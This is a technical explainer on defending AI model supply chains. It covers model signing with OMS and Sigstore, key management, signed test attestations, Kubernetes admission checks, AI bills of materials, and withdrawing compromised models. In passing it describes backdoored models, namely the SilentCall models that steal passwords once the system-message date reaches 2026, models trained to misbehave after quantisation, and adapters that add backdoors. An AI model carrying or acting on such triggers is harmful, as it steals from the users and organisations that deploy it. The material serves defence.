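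NVIDIA signs a model just before publishing it, after training, optimising and packaging it, so the signature can't reveal earlier changes. CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as it exists and again at publication, because an insider could alter it in between. On OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads its AI working group, mentioned interns who sabotaged other interns' training runs by corrupting a saved copy of the model.

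The catalogue also contains a signed copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The signature identifies NVIDIA as the publisher of the copy. To prove that the weights are the ones Meta released, a user would need a signature or a list of hashes from Meta.

### From a folder to a signature file

The signing program starts with the folder that holds the model and works through five steps.

1. It computes a hash of every file, including the configuration, the tokenizer and the chat template.
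2. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest. The manifest takes the form of an in-toto statement, a standard layout for claims about software. The program can also combine all the hashes into one root hash, which other documents can use to refer to the whole model.
3. It signs the manifest and puts the manifest and signature together in an envelope. The envelope format is DSSE, short for Dead Simple Signing Envelope.
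4. It adds the material that a verifier needs. For an organisation with its own PKI, this is the chain of certificates. For a bare key, it is the public key.
5. It saves the result as a separate file, by default `model.sig`, which the publisher distributes with the model.

Because the signature is in a separate file, one tool can sign models in any format without altering them. The signature is also valid for an identical copy of the model from any other site. But anyone who passes the model on can delete the signature file, so a server must refuse unsigned models. Otherwise, an attacker can change the model and leave out the signature to avoid the check.

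A publisher could instead sign each file separately, but Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that someone could then mix files from different releases. An attacker could combine this year's weights with last year's chat template, and both signatures would be valid even if the publisher had replaced that template because of a flaw. If one signature covers the whole manifest, the combination fails verification.

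Hashing files individually also saves time. NVIDIA's copy of Llama 3.1 takes up 131 gigabytes. If one processor core can hash a gigabyte per second, it needs more than two minutes for the whole model. Eight cores working on different files need about 16 seconds if the disk can keep up. The program can also split extremely large files and hash the pieces in parallel.

### What verification detects

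To check a model from NGC, a user downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, then runs OpenSSF's free verification tool. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the tool first verifies the signature on the manifest, which lists the files' hashes. It then hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the manifest.

| What someone does to the signed model | Result of verification |
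|---|---|
| Changes one byte in a file | Fails, because the file's hash is different |
| Deletes a file | Fails, because a listed file is missing |
| Adds a file | Fails, unless the user has chosen to ignore unsigned files |
| Changes a file and edits the manifest to match | Fails, because the signature doesn't fit the new manifest |
| Replaces the model and its signature with an older signed release | Passes |

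Red Hat demonstrated the second case with IBM's Granite 3.2. After the deletion of `config.json`, the tool reported a signature mismatch.

Sigstore's *Releases* lists an option to ignore unsigned files, which is convenient when a folder also contains logs or notes but can be dangerous in production. If a publisher signed a model with weights only in an older format, an attacker could add a safetensors file with different weights. With the option on, verification would still succeed, and vLLM, which prefers safetensors, would load the attacker's file.

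The last case in the table is a limit of signing itself. Signing exposes altered files, but a distributor can still supply an old release with a known flaw and its genuine signature. CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model doesn't cover this case. An organisation can prevent it by recording the root hash of the release it approved and accepting no other.

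The verifier also needs a trustworthy copy of the publisher's certificate. NVIDIA tells users to download it from the same service that supplies the models. An intruder who controlled that service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together, and the tool would still report success. A vetting team should get the certificate once, confirm it with NVIDIA through a separate channel, and keep its own copy.

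### Three ways to hold the signing key

An organisation that signs its approved models with OMS can use its own PKI, a bare key with no certificate (as ai-quarantine does), or a short-lived certificate from Sigstore.

To sign with Sigstore, a person logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, or an automated job proves its identity through the platform that runs it. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate for that identity. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public, append-only log. Years later, a verifier can use the log entry to confirm that the signature was made while the certificate was valid.

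Anyone with a GitHub account can get a genuine Sigstore certificate, so the verifier must check who made a signature as well as whether it is valid. To do this, the user gives the tool the expected identity and login provider. An attacker who takes over the company's signing account, or the automated job that signs for it, can still sign as the company. Sigstore's log records these signatures, but the company will only notice them there if someone checks the log for signatures it didn't make.

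| | Own PKI | Bare key | Sigstore |
|---|---|---|---|
| What servers need in advance | The organisation's root certificate | The public key | The signer's identity and login provider, and Sigstore's root keys |
| How long a stolen key works | Until it expires or servers learn of its revocation | Until every server stops trusting it | Minutes |
| Main work for the organisation | Running a certificate authority | Protecting one key and distributing its public half | Protecting accounts and watching the log |
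| What the public can see | Nothing | Nothing | Who signed and when |

Sigstore recommends its own method for every machine-learning pipeline, and Maruseac describes the traditional methods as a stopgap for organisations that haven't adopted it. That advice suits organisations that publish models for strangers to use. A company that signs models only for its own servers has less use for a public log, because its servers probably trust its root certificate already and some may have no internet access. The company can also run a private copy of Sigstore, which still uses short-lived certificates and hides the log from outsiders, but it then has another service to maintain.

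### From the root certificate to the signing key

A bank with its own PKI might have three levels of certificate. The root lasts 20 years, and the bank keeps the root's private key on a machine with no network connection. The root signs a five-year certificate for an intermediate authority that deals only with software and models. The intermediate authority signs a one-year certificate for the service that signs approved models.

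Each production server stores the root certificate. When it receives a model, it reads the other two certificates from the signature file. It checks that the root signed the intermediate certificate, that the intermediate authority signed the service's certificate, and that the service's key signed the manifest. The server mustn't take the root from the signature file, because an attacker could supply a complete chain of their own.

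The levels limit the damage if someone steals the service's key. The intermediate authority revokes one certificate and issues another, and no server needs a new root. The server must also check what a certificate is for. The bank may use the same root for its website and staff email certificates, and a server that accepted any of them could load a model signed with a key from an employee's laptop.

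The bank can keep the service's private key in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without releasing the key. The OMS tool can use these devices through the standard PKCS #11 interface. Because an intruder could still use the key without copying it, the bank has to restrict who can request signatures. It could accept requests only from the vetting service and require a second person's approval for any exception. It should also compare the device's signature count with the pipeline's approval records and investigate any extra signatures.

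A model can stay in service after its signing certificate expires, so the bank gets a timestamp for the signature from a trusted authority. It sends the authority a hash of the signature, and the authority adds the time and signs the result. A server that loads the model two years later can then confirm that the signature existed while the certificate was valid.

Timestamps also make revocation more precise. If a thief copied the key on 10 March and the bank found out on 1 April, the bank can reject every signature made from 10 March onwards and keep the earlier ones. Without timestamps from an independent authority, it would have to reject them all, because the thief could set a computer's clock back to February before signing.

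A revocation has no effect on a server until the server receives it. A server without internet access needs a local copy of the revocation list, and if the bank updates that copy weekly, a stolen key could work there for another week. Sigstore's manual for version 1.1.1 of the OMS tool covers neither revocation lists nor independent timestamps for ordinary certificates. Before relying on the tool, the bank should test it on a model signed with a revoked certificate.

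### Three kinds of claim

CoSAI divides the claims that people can sign about a model into three kinds, which differ in how much a verifier can check independently. All three include the words "as attested by" and the signer's identity, because the reader has to decide whether to trust that signer.

| Kind of claim | Example | How a verifier could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | NVIDIA released a model with these hashes | Hash the files |
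| Provenance | This model is a quantised version of that one | Repeat the quantisation |
| Property | This model passed test suite 3.2 on 3 December | Repeat the test |

A publisher's ordinary signature is an integrity claim, whereas "Passed this test suite on this date" is a property claim. A server about to load a model can't repeat a test that takes several hours, so it can check only that the right party signed the claim and that the claim refers to the files it is loading. If the claim turns out to be false, CoSAI's remedy is to trust that signer less in future.

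CoSAI also describes three levels of maturity. At the first, an organisation treats a model as a sealed package and signs its contents. At the second, it links the signatures of related models, such as a base model and the models fine-tuned from it. At the third, signed statements also describe how developers made the model and what properties it has, and software enforces a policy based on those statements.

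NVIDIA's signatures are at the first level. An organisation that wants its servers to load only tested models needs part of the third level, because the servers have to read a test result. It can skip much of the second level, since it rarely has reliable information about how an outside publisher trained a model, but it should record its own changes. If it quantises an approved model, a signed provenance claim can link the new files to the old ones, though the quantised version still needs its own test.

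### An example of a signed test result

In plain words, an attestation from an imaginary bank's vetting service might read:

> Northfield Bank's model-vetting service attests that the model with root hash 7c1e…a40b passed version 3.2 of the bank's behavioural test suite on 3 December 2026. The service gave the model 1,200 prompts, using the production chat template, a temperature of 0.7, and imitation shell and email tools. It recorded no violations, as version 12 of the bank's production policy requires. The service signed this statement under its 2026 certificate.

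The real statement would put these details in separate fields that software could read, and would contain the full 64-character hash. It should also include hashes of the test suite and the policy. Otherwise, someone could change the tests later without changing the version number.

The number of prompts lets a reader judge the result. With 1,200 independent prompts and no violations, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for similar prompts is about 0.25%. Without that number, "passed" could refer to a test of 41 prompts. A reader who knows about SilentCall would also want to know whether the model had a shell and which dates the prompts gave.

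If researchers discover a new kind of trigger in January, the bank can add it to version 3.3 of the suite and change its policy to require that version. The December attestation would still be an accurate record of the earlier test, but servers would no longer accept it. The bank wouldn't need to revoke the certificate, a step that would cast doubt on every other model signed with that key. To withdraw a single model, it can add the model's root hash to a list of blocked models.

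### What the format supports in late 2026

OMS can in principle include such statements, but its tools don't yet combine them with the model's signature. In July 2026, Maruseac told the podcast that each signature file could hold only one predicate, the part of an in-toto statement that contains the claim, so a model that has gone through many changes and tests could need tens of files. Maruseac's group won't release version 2 until a single file can hold all the claims, including those about test scores and quantisation. Version 1.2 was due "soon".

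The group hadn't settled the design. One proposal puts each signed statement on its own line of a shared file. Maruseac noted that someone could delete a line, and that some tools might not understand every kind of statement.

The developer ralphbean argues in *OMS model signature and other attestations* for keeping test results and other claims out of the model's own signature. If the signed manifest included the hash of a file of attestations, adding a later security scan to that file would invalidate the signature. Users can guard against deleted attestations by refusing any model that lacks the ones they require. In December, ralphbean (2025) proposed that the signing tool leave attestation files out of the manifest by default.

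This arrangement suits vetting because the publisher signs the files once, and each organisation that tests the model can add its own statement later with its own key. Deleting a "passed" statement would only stop the model from loading, but deleting a "failed" one is more serious because the model would then look like one that nobody has found fault with. An organisation should therefore keep its list of blocked models on a system it controls, not in a file distributed with the model.

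A pipeline can already sign the files with OMS, then sign the test result as a separate in-toto statement about the same root hash. In-toto has a general layout for software test results, but details such as the temperature and the imitation tools would need extra fields. Another organisation's software couldn't interpret those fields unless both organisations had agreed on them, so the statement would be most useful inside the organisation that made it. ai-quarantine's verdict file has the same limitation.

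The software is also young, though NVIDIA uses OMS for its whole catalogue and Kaggle, which also hosts models, has been building it into its uploads. Sigstore labels version 1.1.1 of the tool "alpha". Red Hat's *Release Notes* for its commercial signing product list AI model signing as a technology preview, meaning that Red Hat doesn't yet fully support it in production.

Signing on Hugging Face doesn't seem to have changed since NVIDIA agreed to buy the company. Huang (2026) announced the $12.9 billion deal on 3 September in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promising help with safety and model evaluation but not mentioning signatures. Neither company appears to have announced signing for all the site's models since. An organisation should therefore still expect unsigned models from Hugging Face. It can sign them itself after testing, much as Red Hat downloaded Granite from the site and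 signed it for its demonstration.

### How a bad model gets a valid signature

The most direct way to get a valid signature on a backdoored model is to steal the signing key. CoSAI cites the 2020 SolarWinds incident as an example of a leaked key, but in the best-known part of that attack the intruders didn't need the key. They inserted malicious code into the company's build system. The company then signed the infected software as usual and sent it to customers, so a hardware security module would not have stopped the intruders.

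An intruder in a vetting pipeline could do the same by sending the signing service a false test result. The organisation would then have to work out when the intrusion began and retest everything signed since.

CoSAI notes that when different systems produce the model, the claim and the signature, attackers who want to hide their involvement have to compromise several parties. A bank could give the static scanner and the behavioural sandbox different keys on different machines, and require each to sign a statement about the same root hash. An intruder who controlled the sandbox could then falsify the behavioural result, but would still need a genuine pass from the scanner. Separate keys would not protect against a backdoor in the weights, because the scanner would miss it.

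### Signatures that have to last for years

The security of all these signatures also depends on the mathematics behind them. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms chosen to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

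An organisation can't tell from this statement whether its model signatures use an affected algorithm, but the common ones will need replacing eventually. In version 1.1.1 of the OMS tool, a signing key in hardware has to use one of three elliptic curves, all of which a powerful enough quantum computer could break. Signatures may also be slower to change than encryption. PQShield's *CISA helps identify product categories ready for transition to PQC* reports that several types of product already encrypt data with post-quantum algorithms but don't yet use them for all their signatures. CISA is the US government's cybersecurity agency.

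A spy can record an encrypted message today and read it once the algorithm is broken, but a forger can't use a future break to put a bad model on a server in 2026. If the algorithm is broken by 2032 and the bank's servers still accept it, though, a forger could work out the private key, sign a new model and date the signature 2026. A timestamp wouldn't help if the timestamp authority's algorithm had also been broken. The bank then couldn't tell its own old signatures from forgeries unless it had kept a separate, protected record of what it signed.

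It can avoid this by signing its models again before the old algorithm fails:

1. Verify each model's old signature and recompute the hashes of its files.
2. Sign the manifest and the test results with a post-quantum algorithm.
3. Install the new root certificate on every server.
4. Set the servers to refuse signatures that use the old algorithm.

The bank doesn't have to repeat the behavioural tests, because the files are the same. The last step is essential, since a server that accepts either signature is only as secure as the weaker one. If the hash function is the weakness, the bank also has to build new manifests with a stronger one, because a new signature on the old hashes wouldn't stop an attacker who could make a different file with the same hash.

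The third step could take the longest, because a root certificate may last 20 years and some servers may run software that can't verify the new signatures. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the US National Security Agency gave similar advice to operators of national security systems on 2 December. The agency told them to list the public-key algorithms they use, modernise their PKI and decide what to do about equipment they can't update. New purchases for those systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027.

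The choice of a new algorithm isn't entirely settled either. Otto also reports that Anthropic published separate research that week on the mathematics of lattices, which underlies ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard. Anthropic said its method does not break the standard in practice, but that the company had become "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. The joint statement says the newly announced weaknesses are unrelated to this research. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, another signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though the attack affected no system in use.

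NIST has also standardised SLH-DSA, a signature scheme that relies on hash functions rather than lattices. Its signatures are roughly 8 to 50 kilobytes, which is a drawback for websites that send them with every connection but negligible next to a 16-gigabyte model. An organisation that signs a few models a month could therefore use SLH-DSA alone, or sign each model with both SLH-DSA and a lattice-based scheme and require both signatures to be valid, so that a forger would have to break both schemes.

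## Checking the signature before a model runs: Kubernetes clusters

A signature has no effect on a server that doesn't check it. If a bank signs every model it approves but its servers load models without checking signatures, an engineer can still start an unsigned model and an attacker can still alter a signed one. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* points out that OpenSSF's signing tools leave users to enforce verification when they deploy a model.

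Many organisations run their servers on Kubernetes, open-source software that starts programs on a group of machines, called a cluster, and restarts any program that fails. Each program runs in a pod, which is one or more containers that share storage and a network address. Every request to create a pod goes through the cluster's API server, so that server is a good place to enforce a rule. According to the Kubernetes documentation, an admission controller intercepts a request after the cluster has confirmed who sent it and what they may do, but before the request is stored.

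### Starting a model server under Sigstore's operator

Sigstore's Model Validation Operator is an add-on that uses admission control to trigger a check of a model, such as a signed chat model that a bank keeps on a shared disk.

1. An administrator creates a ModelValidation resource in the bank's namespace, which is a named section of the cluster. The resource gives the model's folder, the signature file and the signer to expect, which can be a Sigstore identity, a public key or a certificate authority.
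2. An engineer requests a pod to run the model server and puts a label on it that asks for validation.
3. The operator intercepts the request, finds the label and adds an init container, which has to finish before the pod's main container can start.
4. The init container runs OpenSSF's verification tool on the model's folder.
5. If verification succeeds, the init container exits and the model server starts. If it fails, the init container reports an error and the server never starts.

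Kubernetes allows an outside admission check at most 30 seconds, which is too short to hash a very large model. The cluster therefore admits the pod first and checks the files afterwards. Sigstore hopes to package models like container images, so that a cluster could verify a signed manifest at admission without reading all the weights.

The pod must have the label when the cluster creates it. If an engineer forgets the label, the server still runs, but the model's signature isn't checked. Sigstore's separate tool for container images has a similar gap. *Kubernetes Policy Controller* explains that the tool by default checks only namespaces that have opted in, though an administrator can reverse this. The bank needs a cluster-wide rule that rejects any model server without the label.

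The organisation also needs to control the server's start command. The operator checks the folder named in the ModelValidation resource, but the start command determines what the server loads, so a server that passes the check could still load a different folder or download an unsigned model by name.

The University of Münster's *Image Validation* warns users of its cluster that anyone with write access to a namespace can change or delete a policy stored there. The ModelValidation resource is also stored in a namespace, so an engineer who can edit it could replace the expected signer with their own account.

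Sigstore introduced the operator as "alpha" software, which at the time supported only one ModelValidation resource per namespace. Red Hat's version was still a technology preview on 5 August, according to *RHSA 2026:50911* (2026).

### A signed model refused for its licence

A cluster can also refuse a model whose signature is valid. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) reported one such refusal in November, on a demonstration cluster with no internet access.

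Mikhalev packages models as container images and checks them at admission with Kyverno, a program that enforces rules on a cluster. Kyverno's *ImageValidatingPolicy* rules can verify an image's signature and signed statements about the image. Mikhalev's policy has four conditions.

| Condition | Refused model |
|---|---|
| The image comes from the cluster's own registry, and the pod identifies it by hash | Met |
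| The operator's key signed the image | Met |
| The image has a bill of materials signed with the same key | Met |
| The bill declares an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence | Not met: GPL version 3 only |

The site didn't allow this model's licence, although nobody had tampered with the files or stolen a key, and the signature correctly showed who had approved them. According to Mikhalev, the usual policy has only the first two conditions, so it would also admit a model that someone signed by mistake or whose licence changed between releases.

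Mikhalev runs seven test pods against the policy daily and after every change. The cluster has to admit one and refuse the other six, each for the right reason. In the run of 18 October, it refused an unsigned model and one without a bill of materials, and gave a different reason for each. If the test checked only for refusals, a broken licence rule could go unnoticed because the model failed some other rule.

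The licence rule relies on what the bill declares. If the person who wrote the bill copied the wrong licence from the publisher's web page, the cluster would admit the model. The published rule also needs to find only one allowed licence in the bill, so a bill that listed one model under MIT and another under GPL would pass. A site that objects to GPL would want a rule that checks every model's licence.

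A similar rule could require a signed test result, such as a pass on a particular version of the bank's behavioural tests. A model would then have to meet separate conditions for its signature, licence and test result.

### What an AI bill of materials contains

A bill of materials for AI is a structured list of an AI system's components and where they came from. Companies already keep such lists for ordinary software so that they can look up which products use a component when someone finds a flaw in it. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) lists faster responses to vulnerabilities and breaches as a benefit of the AI version.

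In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for these bills. Cybersecurity agencies from all G7 countries agreed on 50 elements, divided into seven groups.

| Group | Examples of elements |
|---|---|
| The bill itself | Author, date, author's signature |
| System | Components, flow of data between them |
| Models | Producer, hash, licence, description |
| Datasets | Origin, sensitivity, licence |
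| Infrastructure | Software and hardware needed to run the system |
| Security | Controls, certifications, known vulnerabilities |
| Performance | Robustness scores, uptime |

For vetting, the hash matters most because it ties the bill of materials to particular files. But the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group lets the author hash the weights, the model file or other related files, so a bill could follow the guidance without including a hash of the chat template. An author without access to the file can also enter the hash as unknown. A cluster that relies on these bills should refuse any that don't include a hash for every file the server will read.

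The description should include the model's lineage, meaning the models it came from and any known models made from it. This helps when someone finds a fault in a base model, as long as the publisher has told the truth. A publisher who poisoned a model can leave the poisoned dataset out of the description.

No element is specifically for a customer's own vetting result. The closest is a field for security metrics, such as resistance to manipulation. Knowing a system's level of autonomy would help an organisation judge how much damage a compromised model could do. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered adding this information, but decided against a separate element.

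The elements are voluntary and supplement the general list for software. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says a bill of materials is not enough unless organisations connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners. A larger group of agencies updated the general list in July 2026 in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*, the general list replaces a US list from 2021 and also applies to AI software.

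### Changes after approval

Engineers usually change a model after it has been approved. They might quantise it to fit on a smaller GPU, edit the chat template, or rewrite the system prompt. They might also add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the server combines with the model's own, usually to suit it to one task. All of these changes can affect the model's behaviour, but only some alter the signed files.

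| Change | Signed files | New behavioural test |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised copy | Replaced by new files, which need a new signature | Full test of the copy |
| Adapter kept in another folder | Unchanged | Full test with the adapter loaded |
| Template edited in the signed folder | Changed, so verification fails | Full test with the new template |
| Template supplied separately | Unchanged | Full test with the new template |
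| New system prompt | Unchanged | Repeat the tests with the new prompt |
| New tools or documents | Unchanged | Test how the model uses them |

Quantisation needs a full test because an attacker can train a model to behave well at full precision and badly once someone quantises it.

Adapters are easier to overlook. An adapter is often less than a hundredth the size of the model, but it can add a backdoor to a model that had none. Some servers, including vLLM, can load adapters while running, after the start-up check has finished. The bank should switch this feature off or have the server verify each adapter before loading it.

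A new system prompt can activate an existing backdoor. The SilentCall models began stealing passwords when the date in their system message reached 2026, so an engineer who added the date to the prompt could have triggered the theft without changing a signed file. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026), which covers models that run on a customer's own machines, makes a similar point about prompts and retrieved documents. A signature can prove where a document came from, but not that it's safe for a model to read.

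The bank could keep the system prompt and the adapter as files, list their hashes in the manifest alongside the model's hash, and approve the combination. This works only if the server reads those files. In many applications, another program sends the system prompt with each request, so the check at start-up does not cover it. The bank then has to control changes to that program as well.

Repeating a test doesn't have to take long. If a model takes five seconds to answer each of 1,200 prompts and the sandbox runs eight at a time, the test takes about 12 and a half minutes. The bank could run it after every change to the system prompt, and wouldn't have to judge which changes are too small to matter.

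### The cost of hashing large models

An organisation may be tempted to skip verification if it delays every server. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) measures this delay and presents a faster method that runs on the GPU. In its tests, hashing GPT2-XL, an older language model with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function.

The model takes up about 8.6 gigabytes, so the rate is a third of a gigabyte per second. The table applies that rate to larger models. The last column assumes that 16 processor cores share the work equally and that the disk can read the data fast enough.

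| Size of model | One core | 16 cores |
|---|---|---|
| 8.6 GB (GPT2-XL) | 26 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 16 GB | 48 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 131 GB | 6.6 minutes | 25 seconds |
| 1,000 GB | 50 minutes | 3 minutes |

These times are for the slowest case. Recent processors have special instructions for SHA-256, and at a gigabyte per second the times would be about a third as long.

The delay recurs whenever the cluster creates a pod. If demand rises and the bank starts 20 more servers for a 131-gigabyte model, together they must read 2.6 terabytes to check it and may need to read the same amount again to load it. The shared disk could then cause more delay than the hashing.

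Sentry divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many blocks at once on the GPU, and combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. Its fastest version was usually 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on the CPU. The largest gain was for GPT2-XL with SHA-3, a newer hash function. If that was also the 26-second case, the GPU took about a tenth of a second. The gains with SHA-256 were smaller, up to 30 times on the main test machine and 52 times on an A100, a data-centre GPU.

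Gan and Ghodsi compared Sentry with a program that hashes a model sequentially. OpenSSF's tool can hash several files at once, so Sentry's advantage over it would probably be smaller. The largest model Gan and Ghodsi tested was GPT2-XL, which fits on one GPU. A model spread over eight GPUs would need a way to combine the GPUs' results, and how fast that would run is unknown.

### Between the disk and the GPU

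The init container checks the files before the model server loads them, so someone who can write to the shared disk could replace the weights in between. A large model may take minutes to load, which gives an attacker more time.

Restarts create a longer gap between the check and loading the model. If the model server crashes, Kubernetes normally restarts its container in the same pod without rerunning the init container. A pod can run for months, so an attacker could change the files in March, crash the server in April and have it load the altered model unchecked.

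The simplest remedy is to let only the signing pipeline write to the disk that holds approved models. Making the disk read-only for the model server isn't enough if other pods can still write to it. The bank can also have the server's start command verify the files every time the container starts. This covers restarts after a crash, but leaves a short gap between the check and loading in which the files could change.

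Sentry closes this gap by hashing the weights once they are in the GPU's memory. It also works when a server copies weights straight from storage to the GPU, bypassing the main memory where ordinary tools hash them. The fastest version needed only 54 megabytes of extra GPU memory for GPT2-XL. A version that first gathered the weights into one block needed another 8.6 gigabytes.

The bank would still need the ordinary file check, because Sentry's model hash covers the weights but not the chat template or tokenizer. It would also have to compute and sign Sentry's hash when it approves the model, since combining the blocks in pairs gives a different result from hashing the file. Sentry can also sign a hash for each layer, so the bank could confirm that fine-tuning changed only the intended layers.

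Gan and Ghodsi assume that the machine running Sentry is secure. An intruder who controls it could skip the check, alter the weights afterwards, or misuse a good model. Microsoft therefore recommends also checking the machine, using signed hardware reports like those in KNOX. The model still needs its own check because a secure machine can load a poisoned model.

### Withdrawing a model already in service

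If a new scanner found a likely trigger in March 2027 in a model that the bank had approved in December and was running on 40 servers, the model's signature would still be valid.

While a reviewer tests the suspected trigger to see whether the alarm is real, the bank can cut off the model's access to tools and customer records, which limits the damage without stopping the service.

If the backdoor is real, the bank should block new starts before it stops any running servers. Kubernetes usually replaces a deleted pod, so deleting the 40 pods first would only restart the same model. A policy like Mikhalev's can refuse the model by its hash. Sigstore's operator, as its developers describe it, checks only the signature, so the bank would have to remove the signature file from the shared disk. New checks would then fail unless someone restored the file.

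None of this affects the 40 servers already running, because an admission controller acts on requests and a running pod makes no new request. The bank has to find and delete those pods. Their replacements will fail the check and the service will stop, so the bank needs another approved model ready to take over.

Finding every copy can be difficult if teams have started servers without registering them. *Securing the AI supply chain on GKE* (Messenger, 2026) describes k8s-aibom, a free Google tool that monitors a cluster for programs such as vLLM and writes a bill of materials for whatever is running. It marks each finding as declared in the server's settings, inferred from other signs, or unresolved. However, the settings often give only a model's name, which two different versions can share. For those servers, the bank has to compare the hashes of the files on disk. Someone also has to investigate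 the unresolved findings.

The bank also has to withdraw copies made from the model, since quantising a model or adding an adapter may leave its backdoor intact. These copies have different hashes, so blocking the original doesn't block them. If the bank recorded each copy's lineage in a bill of materials, it can find them all there. Otherwise, it has to run the new scanner on every model it has approved.

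Some services do recheck running pods. Google Cloud's *Use the Sigstore signature check* describes one that verifies the signatures of container images after their pods have started. That service doesn't cover model files that a server reads from a separate disk, and a signature check alone would still pass a correctly signed model after someone discovered a backdoor in it.

Microsoft suggests treating access to sensitive files and keys as a lease that the server has to keep renewing. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* proposes something similar for companies that supply confidential weights, where only approved server programs get access, and only while their authorisation is current. The bank could adapt this by having each server check every 24 hours whether its model is still approved. If the servers' checks are spread evenly over the day,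 a withdrawn model runs for another 12 hours on average and 24 at most. Something outside the model has to stop the server when the lease runs out, because the weights are already in memory.

A one-hour lease would cut the average to 30 minutes, but if the approval service failed for more than an hour, every model server in the bank would stop. The choice is harder for a site without a network connection, such as a ship. Microsoft warns that operators of such sites can't rely on live revocation. If staff bring updates aboard once a month, a lease has to last at least a month to keep the model running, so a withdrawn model could stay in use for that long.
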